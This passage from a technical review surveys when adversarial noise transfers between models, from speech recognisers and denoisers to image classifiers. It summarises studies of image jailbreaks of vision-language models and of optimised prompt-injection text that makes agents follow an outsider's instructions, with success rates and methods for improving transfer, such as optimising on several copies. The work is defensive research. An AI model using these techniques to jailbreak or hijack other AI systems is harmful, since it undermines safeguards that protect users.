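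The totals overstate the number of independent trials. The first attack used 98 recordings and 11 phrases, which give at most 1,078 distinct pairs, and many of the saved solutions were for the same pair. If the pairs were independent, zero successes would put the true transfer rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. They are not quite independent, because each recording appears in up to 11 pairs, but a rate above a few per cent would be hard to reconcile with zero successes.

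A bigger limitation is that an attack counted as successful only if the target copy output exactly the chosen phrase. A copy that transcribed the recording as nonsense therefore counted as having resisted the noise.

Some noise did transfer when the attack aimed for a smaller change to the transcription. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues also targeted the transcription the recogniser already ranked second, which might turn "Mary had a little lamb" into "Mary belittled a lamb". Quiet noise then transferred in 6.5% of cases, and louder noise in 40%. For the third-ranked transcription, the rates were 3.0% and 31%. So the copies do share some weaknesses, at least where the wrong transcription is close to the right one.

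### Why whole sentences rarely transfer

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recogniser at a time to find out which parts block transfer. No change to full-sized recognisers raised the transfer rate above zero, so they built a small one with about 250,000 weights that recognised the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies with the same settings and seed, made 4,050 adversarial recordings, and tested each recording on the four copies it wasn't made on. Their attack penalised loud noise but set no firm limit on loudness.

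| Version of the small recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 42% |
| Trainable layers in place of fixed sound features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per recording in place of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| 30 words in place of nine | 19% |
| Four numbers per recording in place of one | 4% |
| Images of handwritten digits in place of sound | 19% |

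The recurrent layer carries information from one frame to the next, so the network's output for each frame depends on the frames before it. Replacing that layer doubled the transfer rate, and having the network output a single label raised it to almost 100%. This fits the finding that targeted noise transfers between some speaker recognition systems, which identify one speaker per recording.

The fall from 42% to 4% for four numbers is roughly what we would expect if each number transferred independently 42% of the time, since $0.42^4$ is about 3%. One of the 11 phrases in the DeepSpeech experiment had eight words, and at the same rate per word it would transfer about once in a thousand attempts. Counting only whole-sentence transfers can therefore hide a good deal of the weakness that models share.

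Multiplying the per-word rates does not explain all of the zeros, though. If each word transferred 19% of the time, as it did for the 30-word recogniser, about 15 of the 2,253 recordings aimed at "open the door" should have transferred, but none did. The training data for a full-sized recogniser contain hundreds of thousands of different words, which presumably lowers the per-word rate further. The recogniser's size also seems to matter, because Abdullah and colleagues trained full-sized recognisers without a recurrent layer and still no noise transferred between them.

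The transfer failures seem to come from the recogniser's structure and its output, and probably not from sound itself. For the last row of the table, Abdullah and colleagues flattened images into a single line of values and fed them through the same kind of network, and the noise transferred less often than it did with sound. When they instead trained ordinary image classifiers of about the same size on MNIST, targeted noise transferred between the copies 100% of the time.

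The same experiments also provide some of the evidence on early stopping that was missing for images. In the version with trainable layers in place of fixed sound features, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, as expected with overfitting, but in the basic version it hardly changed.

### The same attack with a different result

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed the conclusion that speech recognisers inherently resist transfer. They suspected that the earlier noise had overfitted DeepSpeech. They used the same gradient attack but kept the noise between 200 and 4,000 hertz and made it more likely to survive distortion, using a method from work on attacks played through loudspeakers.

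Their source was DeepSpeech 0.1.0. For each of ten commands they saved 150 versions of a two-second song clip as the attack proceeded, then tried the versions that fooled the source on two later releases of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's speech service. Five of the ten commands transferred to at least one target:

| Command | Clips that fooled the source | Also fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also fooled Microsoft's service |
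|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

The two studies ran different tests. Chen and colleagues used different releases of DeepSpeech, not copies that differed by chance. They also counted a success if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's top five. That can't fully explain the different results, because the earlier study also checked the top ten and found nothing. The noise was also strong. The song had only about 2.4 to 16 times the power of the noise, so it is hard to call this a small change to the input.

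The noise probably worked by resembling the spoken command closely enough for a good recogniser to pick it out, rather than by exploiting quirks of DeepSpeech. In the table, "Turn off the light" fooled Microsoft's service 87 times out of 92 but never fooled the later DeepSpeech, which would be odd if the noise relied on those quirks. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the earlier noise's failure to its containing only weak features of the target phrase. They also found that two-second clips gave better results than a four-second clip, in which the attack stretched the word "weather" to about twice its natural length.

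This suggests that the noise in the first study had overfitted, in the sense that a different search found noise that transferred better. It doesn't show that equally quiet noise would have transferred between the nine copies, since neither study tested this with the improved attack.

### Speech denoisers

If the main obstacle were the need to produce one exact sentence, an untargeted attack should transfer much better. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested one on four speech denoisers, which take a noisy recording and return cleaner speech. The attack only had to make the output unintelligible. The noise had to stay at least 12 decibels below the loudest level that the recording would mask, according to a model of human hearing.

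Without an attack, the denoisers' output scored about 0.04 higher on average than their input on a standard measure of intelligibility that runs from −1 to 1. Noise made for a particular denoiser caused that denoiser to lower the score by between 0.49 and 1.25. In a listening test on three of the four denoisers, people could make out almost none of the words in the output. The other denoisers worked normally when given the same noise, raising the score by 0.03 to 0.08.

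The noise also failed to transfer between three released versions of the Demucs denoiser. Schwarzer and colleagues then made the attack easier by allowing louder noise and optimising it on two versions at once. This made the third version's output somewhat worse, but it stayed intelligible. The effect grew with background noise, which can hide more adversarial noise.

So transfer can fail even when the attack doesn't demand one exact output. The limit on loudness may explain much of the failure here. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that an earlier attack with audible noise did transfer between denoisers, and enlarging the noise also helped it transfer between the small MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues. The evidence also comes from only two source models, which is a very small sample.

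### Images shown to vision-language models

A vision-language model writes answers to questions about images. It usually consists of a vision network, a language model and a small connector network that converts the vision network's output into input for the language model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make such models comply with harmful requests. Each image had to work for many requests, and another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

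In tests on more than 40 open models, an image optimised on one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 steps. It had little or no effect on the others, even when the two models shared a vision network or a language model. Optimising on eight varied models at once didn't help. In three such attempts, the image worked on all eight models but on no others.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made the targets more and more like the source. They started with models with identical initial weights, some trained on additional data. On these targets the harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Training the source model further also weakened the attack. After three passes over the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% with no attack.

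One variant resisted the noise completely. Its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, whereas the source model went through only the joint stage. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this amounts to starting the joint stage with different connector weights. The change is therefore somewhat like changing the random seed for one small part of the model.

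Their last experiment used nine closely related models, eight as sources and the ninth as the target. The image now transferred almost as well as possible, except to the variant trained in two stages. When that variant was the target, all eight sources had been trained in one stage, so the image was optimised without any example of two-stage training. Nobody tested whether adding a few two-stage models to the sources would have been enough to make it transfer.

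#### Too many degrees of freedom?

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that an image gives the attacker so much freedom that the optimiser can find one that works on the source models by exploiting something no other model shares. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, which makes about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images. There are only about $10^{104}$ possible strings of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 160,000.

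Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss. In the 100-input example, by contrast, adding source models made the noise less effective on each of them. The eight models therefore seem to have constrained the image very little.

But the number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation. Noise of at most 16 levels on a 224-by-224 image has more than $10^{228{,}000}$ possible forms, yet the best attack in the image benchmark transferred almost every time. The attacker's goal must matter too. That attack needed only a wrong label, while these images had to produce long, compliant answers to many different requests, which leaves more ways to succeed on the source model without transferring.

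### Optimised text

Schaeffer and colleagues contrasted their results with an earlier attack in which optimised text had transferred from open language models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. More recently, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found much less transfer of optimised text in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which studied AI agents that read outside material, such as emails, while carrying out a task. They optimised short texts on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions instead of the user's. They then tried the texts on seven other models, using only tasks on which the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

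| Target | Text made for one task | Text made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Three larger Qwen3 models | 21.7% to 24.7% | 22.3% to 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The texts had only 30 adjustable tokens, so having few degrees of freedom doesn't guarantee transfer. Within the Qwen family, a substantial part of the effect survived even in models many times larger than the source. Some of this effect may have come from the instruction alone. Against Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction with no optimised text succeeded about 25% of the time in one group of tasks and 20% in another, but almost never in the other two.

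The low success rates on other families are weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem. Hofer and colleagues also ran a different attack directly against GPT-5, using its answers to improve the text, and it succeeded only 4.7% of the time. If noise tailored to a target rarely works on it, the failure of noise optimised on other models may reflect the target's general resistance more than a mismatch between models. The DeepSpeech copies and the denoisers are better evidence of overfitting, because direct attacks on those models worked.

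It is also unclear how much the gradient contributed. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, the attack on Qwen3-4B did about as well, at roughly 33% compared with 25% with gradients. The optimised text may have been weak even against the model it was optimised on. If so, a better search could change the transfer rates too.

### Attacks that do transfer in the same settings

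How well an attack transfers can depend heavily on where the attacker searches. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted a recording into the internal features of a large speech model, altered those features, and used a second network to turn the result back into sound, instead of adding noise to the recording directly. The attack was untargeted, and its only source model was Whisper-small, a speech recogniser.

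The altered recordings raised Whisper-small's word error rate from 4.8% to 75.4%. The error rate was 53.0% on Whisper-large, and 39.8% and 42.1% on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, two recognisers with other architectures. Across the targets, error rates were on average 26.6 points higher than with the strongest of the older attacks that Liao and colleagues compared. People who transcribed the altered recordings got only 5.5% of the words wrong. In 86% of direct comparisons, listeners could not tell the altered recording from the original.

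Converting speech to features and back does little damage by itself. The error rate was 6.6% without the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser. However, the attack altered features from WavLM, which, like HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech. The three models may represent speech in similar ways, which would make HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 easier targets than some others.

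An attack's success on its source model did not predict how well it would generalise. One older attack raised Whisper-small's error rate to 99.5%, compared with 75.4% for the new attack. When Liao and colleagues tried both on versions of Whisper-small hardened by adversarial training, the error rate was only about 6% under the older attack, close to the rate on clean recordings, but between 67% and 71% under the new one. Several attacks in the image benchmark were likewise stronger on the source model but generalised less well.

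This attack differs from the one behind the DeepSpeech result in both method and goal. It alters speech features instead of individual sound samples, and any wrong transcription counts as a success. Nobody has yet used it to make another recogniser output a chosen sentence, so it doesn't overturn the DeepSpeech result for targeted noise. An untargeted attack on the denoisers failed, however, which suggests that an easier goal is not enough without a suitable search or a looser limit on the noise. The tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most.

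Optimised images also seem to transfer more easily when the attack aims for a weaker effect. Schaeffer and colleagues mention an earlier study in which such images made the answers of unseen vision-language models more toxic, but did not make those models comply fully with harmful requests. They also mention a later attack whose developers reported full transfer between open models, though they argue that its test differed from theirs in important ways. They say that they failed to find transferable images, but do not claim that none exist.

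### What retraining with a new seed can establish

When a model is retrained with a new seed, most of the usual explanations for a failed transfer don't apply, because the source and target come from the same population of models. If noise optimised on one copy fails on another, the randomness of training is enough to stop that noise. A manufacturer could use this by giving each device different weights, without designing a new architecture.

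The manufacturer can't tell from failed transfer whether the noise overfitted or the copies have no weakness in common. Attacking several copies at once and testing the noise on a held-out copy could settle this, but Abdullah, Warren and colleagues made each piece of noise on a single copy. The closest evidence is the experiment with eight closely related vision-language models, where noise optimised on one model transferred poorly and noise optimised on eight transferred well. If speech recognisers behave in the same way, the protection lasts only until the attacker trains some copies of their own, which takes about two days per copy for DeepSpeech.

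This may not always work. In the two-stage variant, eight sources were not enough, even though all were close relatives of the target. An attacker needs sources that vary in the same way as the target, and closeness in other respects may not be enough.

A failed attack can't establish that a better one would also fail. The 17,243 recordings measure how one method performed at one task, with success defined as one exact phrase. Another 100,000 from the same method would make that measurement more precise, but it still wouldn't cover other methods, tasks or definitions of success. A single successful attack shows that transfer is possible under its conditions. A manufacturer who gives every device a newly trained copy has good evidence of protection against someone who reuses noise made for one other device, but there is no comparable evidence of protection against someone who trains ten copies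 and optimises the noise on all of them.

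## Why some noise transfers: features that models share

The overfitting account explains failed transfer better than successful transfer. For example, when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their noise, it fooled a second network almost every time. Noise fitted only to the quirks of one set of weights should not have done this.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered the main rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that really predict the label, although people can't see them and a small change can reverse them. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker who reverses the patterns can fool any network that relies on them.

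### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues call any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst permitted noise:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]>0,\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

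A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. To see how a pattern can be both reliable and fragile, suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph is on average 0.01 higher for cats than the midpoint and 0.01 lower for dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the values also vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, no single value says much, but their average identifies the animal about 99.7% of the time. An attacker can reverse the pattern by shifting every value by 0.02, or about five levels out of 255. (Real pixels are not independent, so this only illustrates the principle.)

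To show that networks learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. They took a photograph of a dog, added small noise until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They chose the wrong class at random for each image in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labelling every dog "cat".

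| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Noise towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Noise towards a class set by a fixed rule, labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either set. In the random version, the new network could learn from visible features, because noise towards "cat" may add a faint trace of visible cat features. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. They can't explain the result under the fixed rule, because a network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and would get almost every real photograph wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the noise.

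The experiment also bears on transfer, because a second network learned something true of real photographs from the first network's noise, so the noise can't have consisted only of the first network's quirks. If fragile patterns run through the data, independently trained networks will probably pick up many of the same ones, and noise that reverses a pattern for one network will reverse it for the others. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on images carrying noise from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the noise were also the ones that the ResNet-50's noise fooled most often after ordinary training. Five architectures is a small sample, but their explanation predicts this relationship.

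### Noise that is only a model's flaw

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also make noise with no useful pattern in it. The method is an ensemble attack in reverse. Given a source model $f$, ten other networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ trained from different random starting points, a correct label $y$ and a chosen wrong label $t$, the attacker minimises

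$$L(f,x+\delta,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x+\delta,y)$$

The first term pushes the source model towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten models predicting the correct label. Nakkiran tried this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using noise of at most 8 levels, then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the resulting images.

| | Plain PGD | Nakkiran's noise |
|---|---|---|
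| Source model gives the chosen wrong label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained copy gives the same wrong label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: accuracy on labels shifted by the fixed rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The newly trained copy was not used to make the noise. With a limit on the noise's overall length instead of on each pixel, the transfer rate fell from 82.5% to 1.7%. The last two rows show that a network trained on these images learned from what a person would see in them and almost nothing from the noise. Such noise is overfitted to one set of weights and reflects nothing in the data that another network might learn.

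Nakkiran also gave a toy example of how such flaws arise. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule solves it and tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. In this example the vulnerability comes from the model overfitting its training data, and an attack can then overfit to that model's flaws.

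In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial noise exploits useful patterns. They took Nakkiran's result as support, because when the attack avoided the shared patterns, the noise stopped transferring and stopped teaching new networks anything. Both sides therefore agree that some adversarial noise exploits useful patterns and some does not. Nakkiran also objected that every data set has non-robust features by the formal definition, because for any robust feature one can invent a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data. This objection is harder to answer, and it means that the evidence that networks really use such features has to come from the experiments.

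### How much noise is of each kind

An attacker who runs plain PGD doesn't choose between the two kinds of noise. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured which kind the attack finds. They first repeated the experiments on mislabelled images and got similar results. Accuracy was 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule, and fell to 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's noise.

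For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in the random seed, and averaged the four outputs to get $\tilde f(x)$, a list of class probabilities. They then measured how far the noise moved this average:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divisor $\rho$ is its average value for two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the class the noise produces. A score of 1 means that the four other networks react to the noise as they would to a real change of class. A score near 0 means that they hardly react, and Crawford and colleagues call such an altered image an adversarial bug.

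The table gives the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10, for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, is a training method that looks for weights that can be changed slightly with little harm.

| Noise limit (levels out of 255) | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
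| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

So the share of noise that is specific to one model depends on the noise limit. With ordinary training, bugs make up most successful attacks at a limit of one level and almost none at eight. Gradient attacks seem to act mainly on the shared patterns once the limit is large enough to reverse them. The threshold also matters, since only 23.1% of the attacks at one level score below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum.

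Their score measures how much the noise affects other copies, so using it as evidence that feature-based noise transfers would be circular. A score above 0.10 also doesn't mean that the noise fools the other copies. Crawford and colleagues found almost no bugs at a limit of eight levels, but Nakkiran's plain noise, which had the same limit, moved a new copy to the chosen label only about half the time. The networks and the number of attack steps differed, however. Much ordinary noise probably affects every copy to some degree but has its full effect only on its source.

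Bugs are also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made noise by Nakkiran's method with a limit of 16 levels, then applied the same kinds of slight random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training the source model. The model then gave the correct label for 85.7% of the images and still gave the chosen wrong label for only 3.9%. With plain PGD noise, it still gave the wrong label for 95.1%. A test that uses only fragile noise could therefore make almost any change to the input look like a good defence.

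### A theorem about shared noise

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, any two accurate classifiers share adversarial noise. In its model, each image is $x=g(z)$, where $g$ is a generator and $z$ is a list of $d$ hidden numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The hidden numbers might stand for lighting, pose or the shape of an object, for example. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change in $z$ makes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, moving $z$ by a distance $r$ moves the image by at most $Lr$, for some constant $L$.

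Let $f$ and $h$ be two classifiers that disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of images. (In this theorem $\delta$ is that share, and $v$ is the noise.) Suppose also that neither classifier puts too many images into one class: for $f$, no class may hold more than a share $\tfrac12-\delta$. Then for a random image $x$,

$$P\big(\text{some } v \text{ with } \|v\|\le\eta \text{ changes both labels}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}-2\delta$$

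If $\eta=2L$, the right-hand side is about $0.83-2\delta$. Two classifiers that are each wrong on at most 2.5% of images disagree on at most 5%, so for at least 73% of images, some noise of that size fools both. The noise is smaller relative to the image when $d$ is larger. When Fawzi and colleagues scale the images to a typical length of about $\sqrt d$, noise of length $2L$ with $L=1$ is 20% of the image's length if $d=100$ and 2% if $d=10{,}000$.

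This follows because, in a normal distribution with many dimensions, almost every point lies within a distance of 2 or 3 of any region that holds at least half of the probability. By the assumption about class sizes, the region where neither classifier outputs "cat" holds at least half of the probability. A short step therefore moves most images that both classifiers label "cat" into this region, which changes both labels. The $2\delta$ appears because each image on which the classifiers disagree counts against two classes, one for each label.

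The theorem doesn't depend on training, architecture or gradients. It would cover two devices with different secret transformations, since each device's transformation and model together form a classifier. If the assumptions hold and both devices are accurate, no choice of keys can remove all the noise that fools both.

The theorem shows that for most images some suitable $v$ exists, possibly a different one for each image and each pair of classifiers, but it doesn't give an attacker a way to find $v$ from $f$ alone. An attack on $f$ stops once it finds any noise that fools $f$, and Nakkiran's experiment shows that such noise can leave other networks unaffected. The theorem also covers only untargeted attacks, since the two classifiers need not give the same wrong answer.

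The data model is also open to doubt. The result holds for every classifier, which Fawzi and colleagues point out would include a person. If human vision does withstand small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional. The noise in the proof also turns one image that the generator could produce into another, so it may change what the picture shows. The theorem makes shared noise unsurprising, but the evidence that attackers find it comes from experiments.

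### Why slightly robust source models work better

If noise transfers because models share patterns, a source model that relies less on its own quirks should produce noise that transfers better. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested this with ResNet-50 networks hardened to different degrees by adversarial training. The targeted attacks used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and noise of at most 16 levels. The training limit in the table refers to the overall length of the noise, so even a limit of 1 is small for a photograph.

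| Training limit of the source | Success on VGG-16 | Success on Xception | Success on ViT | Success on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 45.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 77.2% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 56.1% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

VGG-16 and Xception are convolutional networks like the source. CLIP is a transformer like ViT, but it learned to match images with captions. Slightly hardening the source made attacks on all four more successful, but success against the convolutional targets peaked at a limit of about 0.1 and then declined.

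Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer to how much the source's and target's features overlap. They altered images so that the source's last internal layer responded as it would to a different image, then checked whether the target's last layer changed in the same way. It mostly did not when the source was an ordinary model. The match improved with slight hardening and worsened again with strong hardening. Their explanation is that slight hardening removes the most easily disturbed patterns, many of which only the source uses, while strong hardening also removes fragile patterns that ordinary targets still use, so an attack on a strongly hardened source no longer disturbs those patterns.

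This complicates Ilyas and colleagues' account, because it suggests that two ordinary networks share fewer fragile features than one might expect. Transfer between them may depend on a few especially vulnerable features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) had already found that many fragile features respond to small parts of visible things, such as a cat's whiskers, and not to unrelated accidents of the data set. That would help explain why such different networks learn some of the same features.

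Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that noise made on hardened models also transfers well to other hardened models. They hardened 36 architectures against noise of at most 2 levels, then made untargeted noise of up to 16 levels on four small models and tested it on eight larger ones. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

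| Source | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The hardened models in the collection mostly score between 57% and 69% on unaltered images, so noise from ordinary models did them fairly little damage, while noise from hardened models did a great deal. Awad and colleagues examined which parts of an image mattered most to each model and found that hardened models rely on features such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary ones rely more on local texture. Hardening seems to make models more alike, so noise made for one is more likely to work on the others.

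Large untargeted noise can also lower accuracy simply by spoiling the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore prefers a limit of 4 levels, and uses it to study purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Noise made through one purifier transferred to others with an average success rate of 80.4%, even though the purifiers used different methods, including filtering, compression and a diffusion model. The classifier was the same each time and nothing was secret, but the result suggests that putting a different transformation in front of a model does not necessarily stop transfer.

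*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak without appealing to shared features. Hardening smooths a source model's loss, which helps transfer, but it also makes the model's gradients less like those of an ordinary target, which reduces transfer. The benefit is larger than the loss only when the hardening is slight. Smoothness probably matters, as the experiments with input diversity suggested, but it can't explain the results on its own. Noise from a hardened source harms hardened targets much more than noise from an ordinary source does, while the difference for ordinary targets is small. That pattern depends on how well source and target match. The paper's other factor, gradient similarity, may largely reflect shared features, measured at a single image.

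They also report that, among the training augmentations they tried, those that made source models generalise best to new images produced the least transferable noise. This conflicts with the theoretical work Yao and colleagues cite, and it suggests that accuracy on new images is a poor guide to how much a model shares with others.

### One network trained 101 times

Transfer rates vary a good deal around their average. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used one network as the source and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they made 100 different pieces of noise and tried each piece on every target. On average, a piece of noise fooled 36% of the targets and made 23% of them give the same wrong label as the source.

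Whether noise transferred depended mostly on the image. Across all 10,000 pieces of noise, the share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.45, but among pieces made for the same image the standard deviation averaged 0.19. In a similar experiment on MNIST, where the mean share was 8%, the standard deviation was 0.18 overall and averaged 0.02 for the same image. Evidently, a minority of images are easy to push into another class on almost any copy.

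On CIFAR-10, transfer still depended on the particular noise and the target, and two pieces of noise for the same image could fool different sets of networks. Transfer also depended on the source's random start. Katzir and Elovici trained a second source and repeated the attack with identical settings. The two sources' noise had the same result on a given target 80% of the time, but mainly because so much of the noise fooled no target. When they left out that noise, agreement fell to 27%, or to 14% if the target also had to give the source's wrong label.

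Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker who can't risk a failure can't rely on transfer. This is reasonable for someone with one source model and one attempt, such as a person trying to get past face recognition at an airport, but less convincing for an attacker with more resources. Katzir and Elovici's attack produces noise that only just crosses the source's decision boundary, and Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that such weak noise is unusually likely to be specific to one model. An attacker who can train networks in the same way can also try each piece of noise on many copies and keep what fools most of them, as Katzir and Elovici did. That wouldn't guarantee success on a particular target, but it would greatly improve the odds.

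### Part shared, part specific

These results fit a mixed account, in which noise from a single model usually has a part that works on other models and a part that works only on its source. For small noise, one can write the gradient of model $i$ at a given image as

$$\nabla_x L_i = s+u_i$$

where $s$ is the average gradient over a population of models and $u_i$ is model $i$'s own departure from it, which averages to zero. Noise $\delta$ made on model $i$ raises the loss of another model $j$ by about $\delta\cdot s+\delta\cdot u_j$. If the models are independent, the second term averages to zero, and only the shared part helps the attacker. On the source itself, the noise also gains from $\delta\cdot u_i$. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, $s$ corresponds to the common pattern of signs. Nakkiran's attack works mainly through $u_i$ while cancelling the effect of $s$, and an ensemble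 attack averages the $u_i$ away.

This division is compatible with any transfer rate, so the size of the shared part has to be measured. That part seems to be large for image classifiers with noise of 8 levels, and very small for speech recognisers that must output one exact sentence.

Which features models share also depends on the models being compared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that noise transfers poorly between networks trained with different kinds of objective, such as predicting labels and filling in hidden parts of an image. Among deepfake detectors, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends strongly on whether the source and target models share an architecture or pretraining. If the models on different devices all start from one public pretrained network, they may therefore have more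 in common than their final weights suggest.

Even networks that learn the same features may arrange them differently. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that store overlapping features in the same internal dimensions, so that changing one feature disturbs others. When correlations in the data made networks arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% with weaker correlations and 5% with none. Random initialisation can therefore block much of the transfer, but only when the data don't determine how the features are arranged.

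If the mixed account is right, a manufacturer who defends its devices by retraining the model from a new random start for each one gives each device a new $u_j$ but the same $s$. Noise copied from one device to another would lose the specific part of its effect and keep the shared part. More devices or random starts couldn't lower the transfer rate below what the shared part allows, and an attacker who trains several copies could estimate $s$ and target it directly.

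To do better, the manufacturer would have to change $s$ by making the devices rely on different features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an extreme case where two models each see a different half of the inputs. Noise aimed at one has no effect on the other, but noise made on a model that sees all the inputs should still fool both. Likewise, a secret transformation has to change which patterns the model relies on in a way that an attacker can't reproduce by training on many transformations of the same kind. It also has to keep enough useful patterns that accuracy doesn't suffer.

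## Giving each copy of a model different parameters

If a manufacturer puts the same network on every device, noise that fools one device fools them all. *Sitatapatra* gives the example of a firm that sells the same camera system to banks and households. An attacker who can't experiment on the camera in a bank vault can buy the cheap home version and optimise the noise on that.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, call this a replication attack. In their example, someone designs an altered road sign by testing it on their own car's network, then waits for other cars with the same network to drive past. The transfer rate between identical copies is 100%. They assume the attacker can query their own copy about a million times but sees only the winning label, because protected hardware hides the weights.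 They also assume the attacker gets only one or a few tries on the victim's copy.

The obvious remedy is to make the copies differ. A manufacturer can do this by giving each copy different parameters, without transforming the input.

### Different weights can compute the same function

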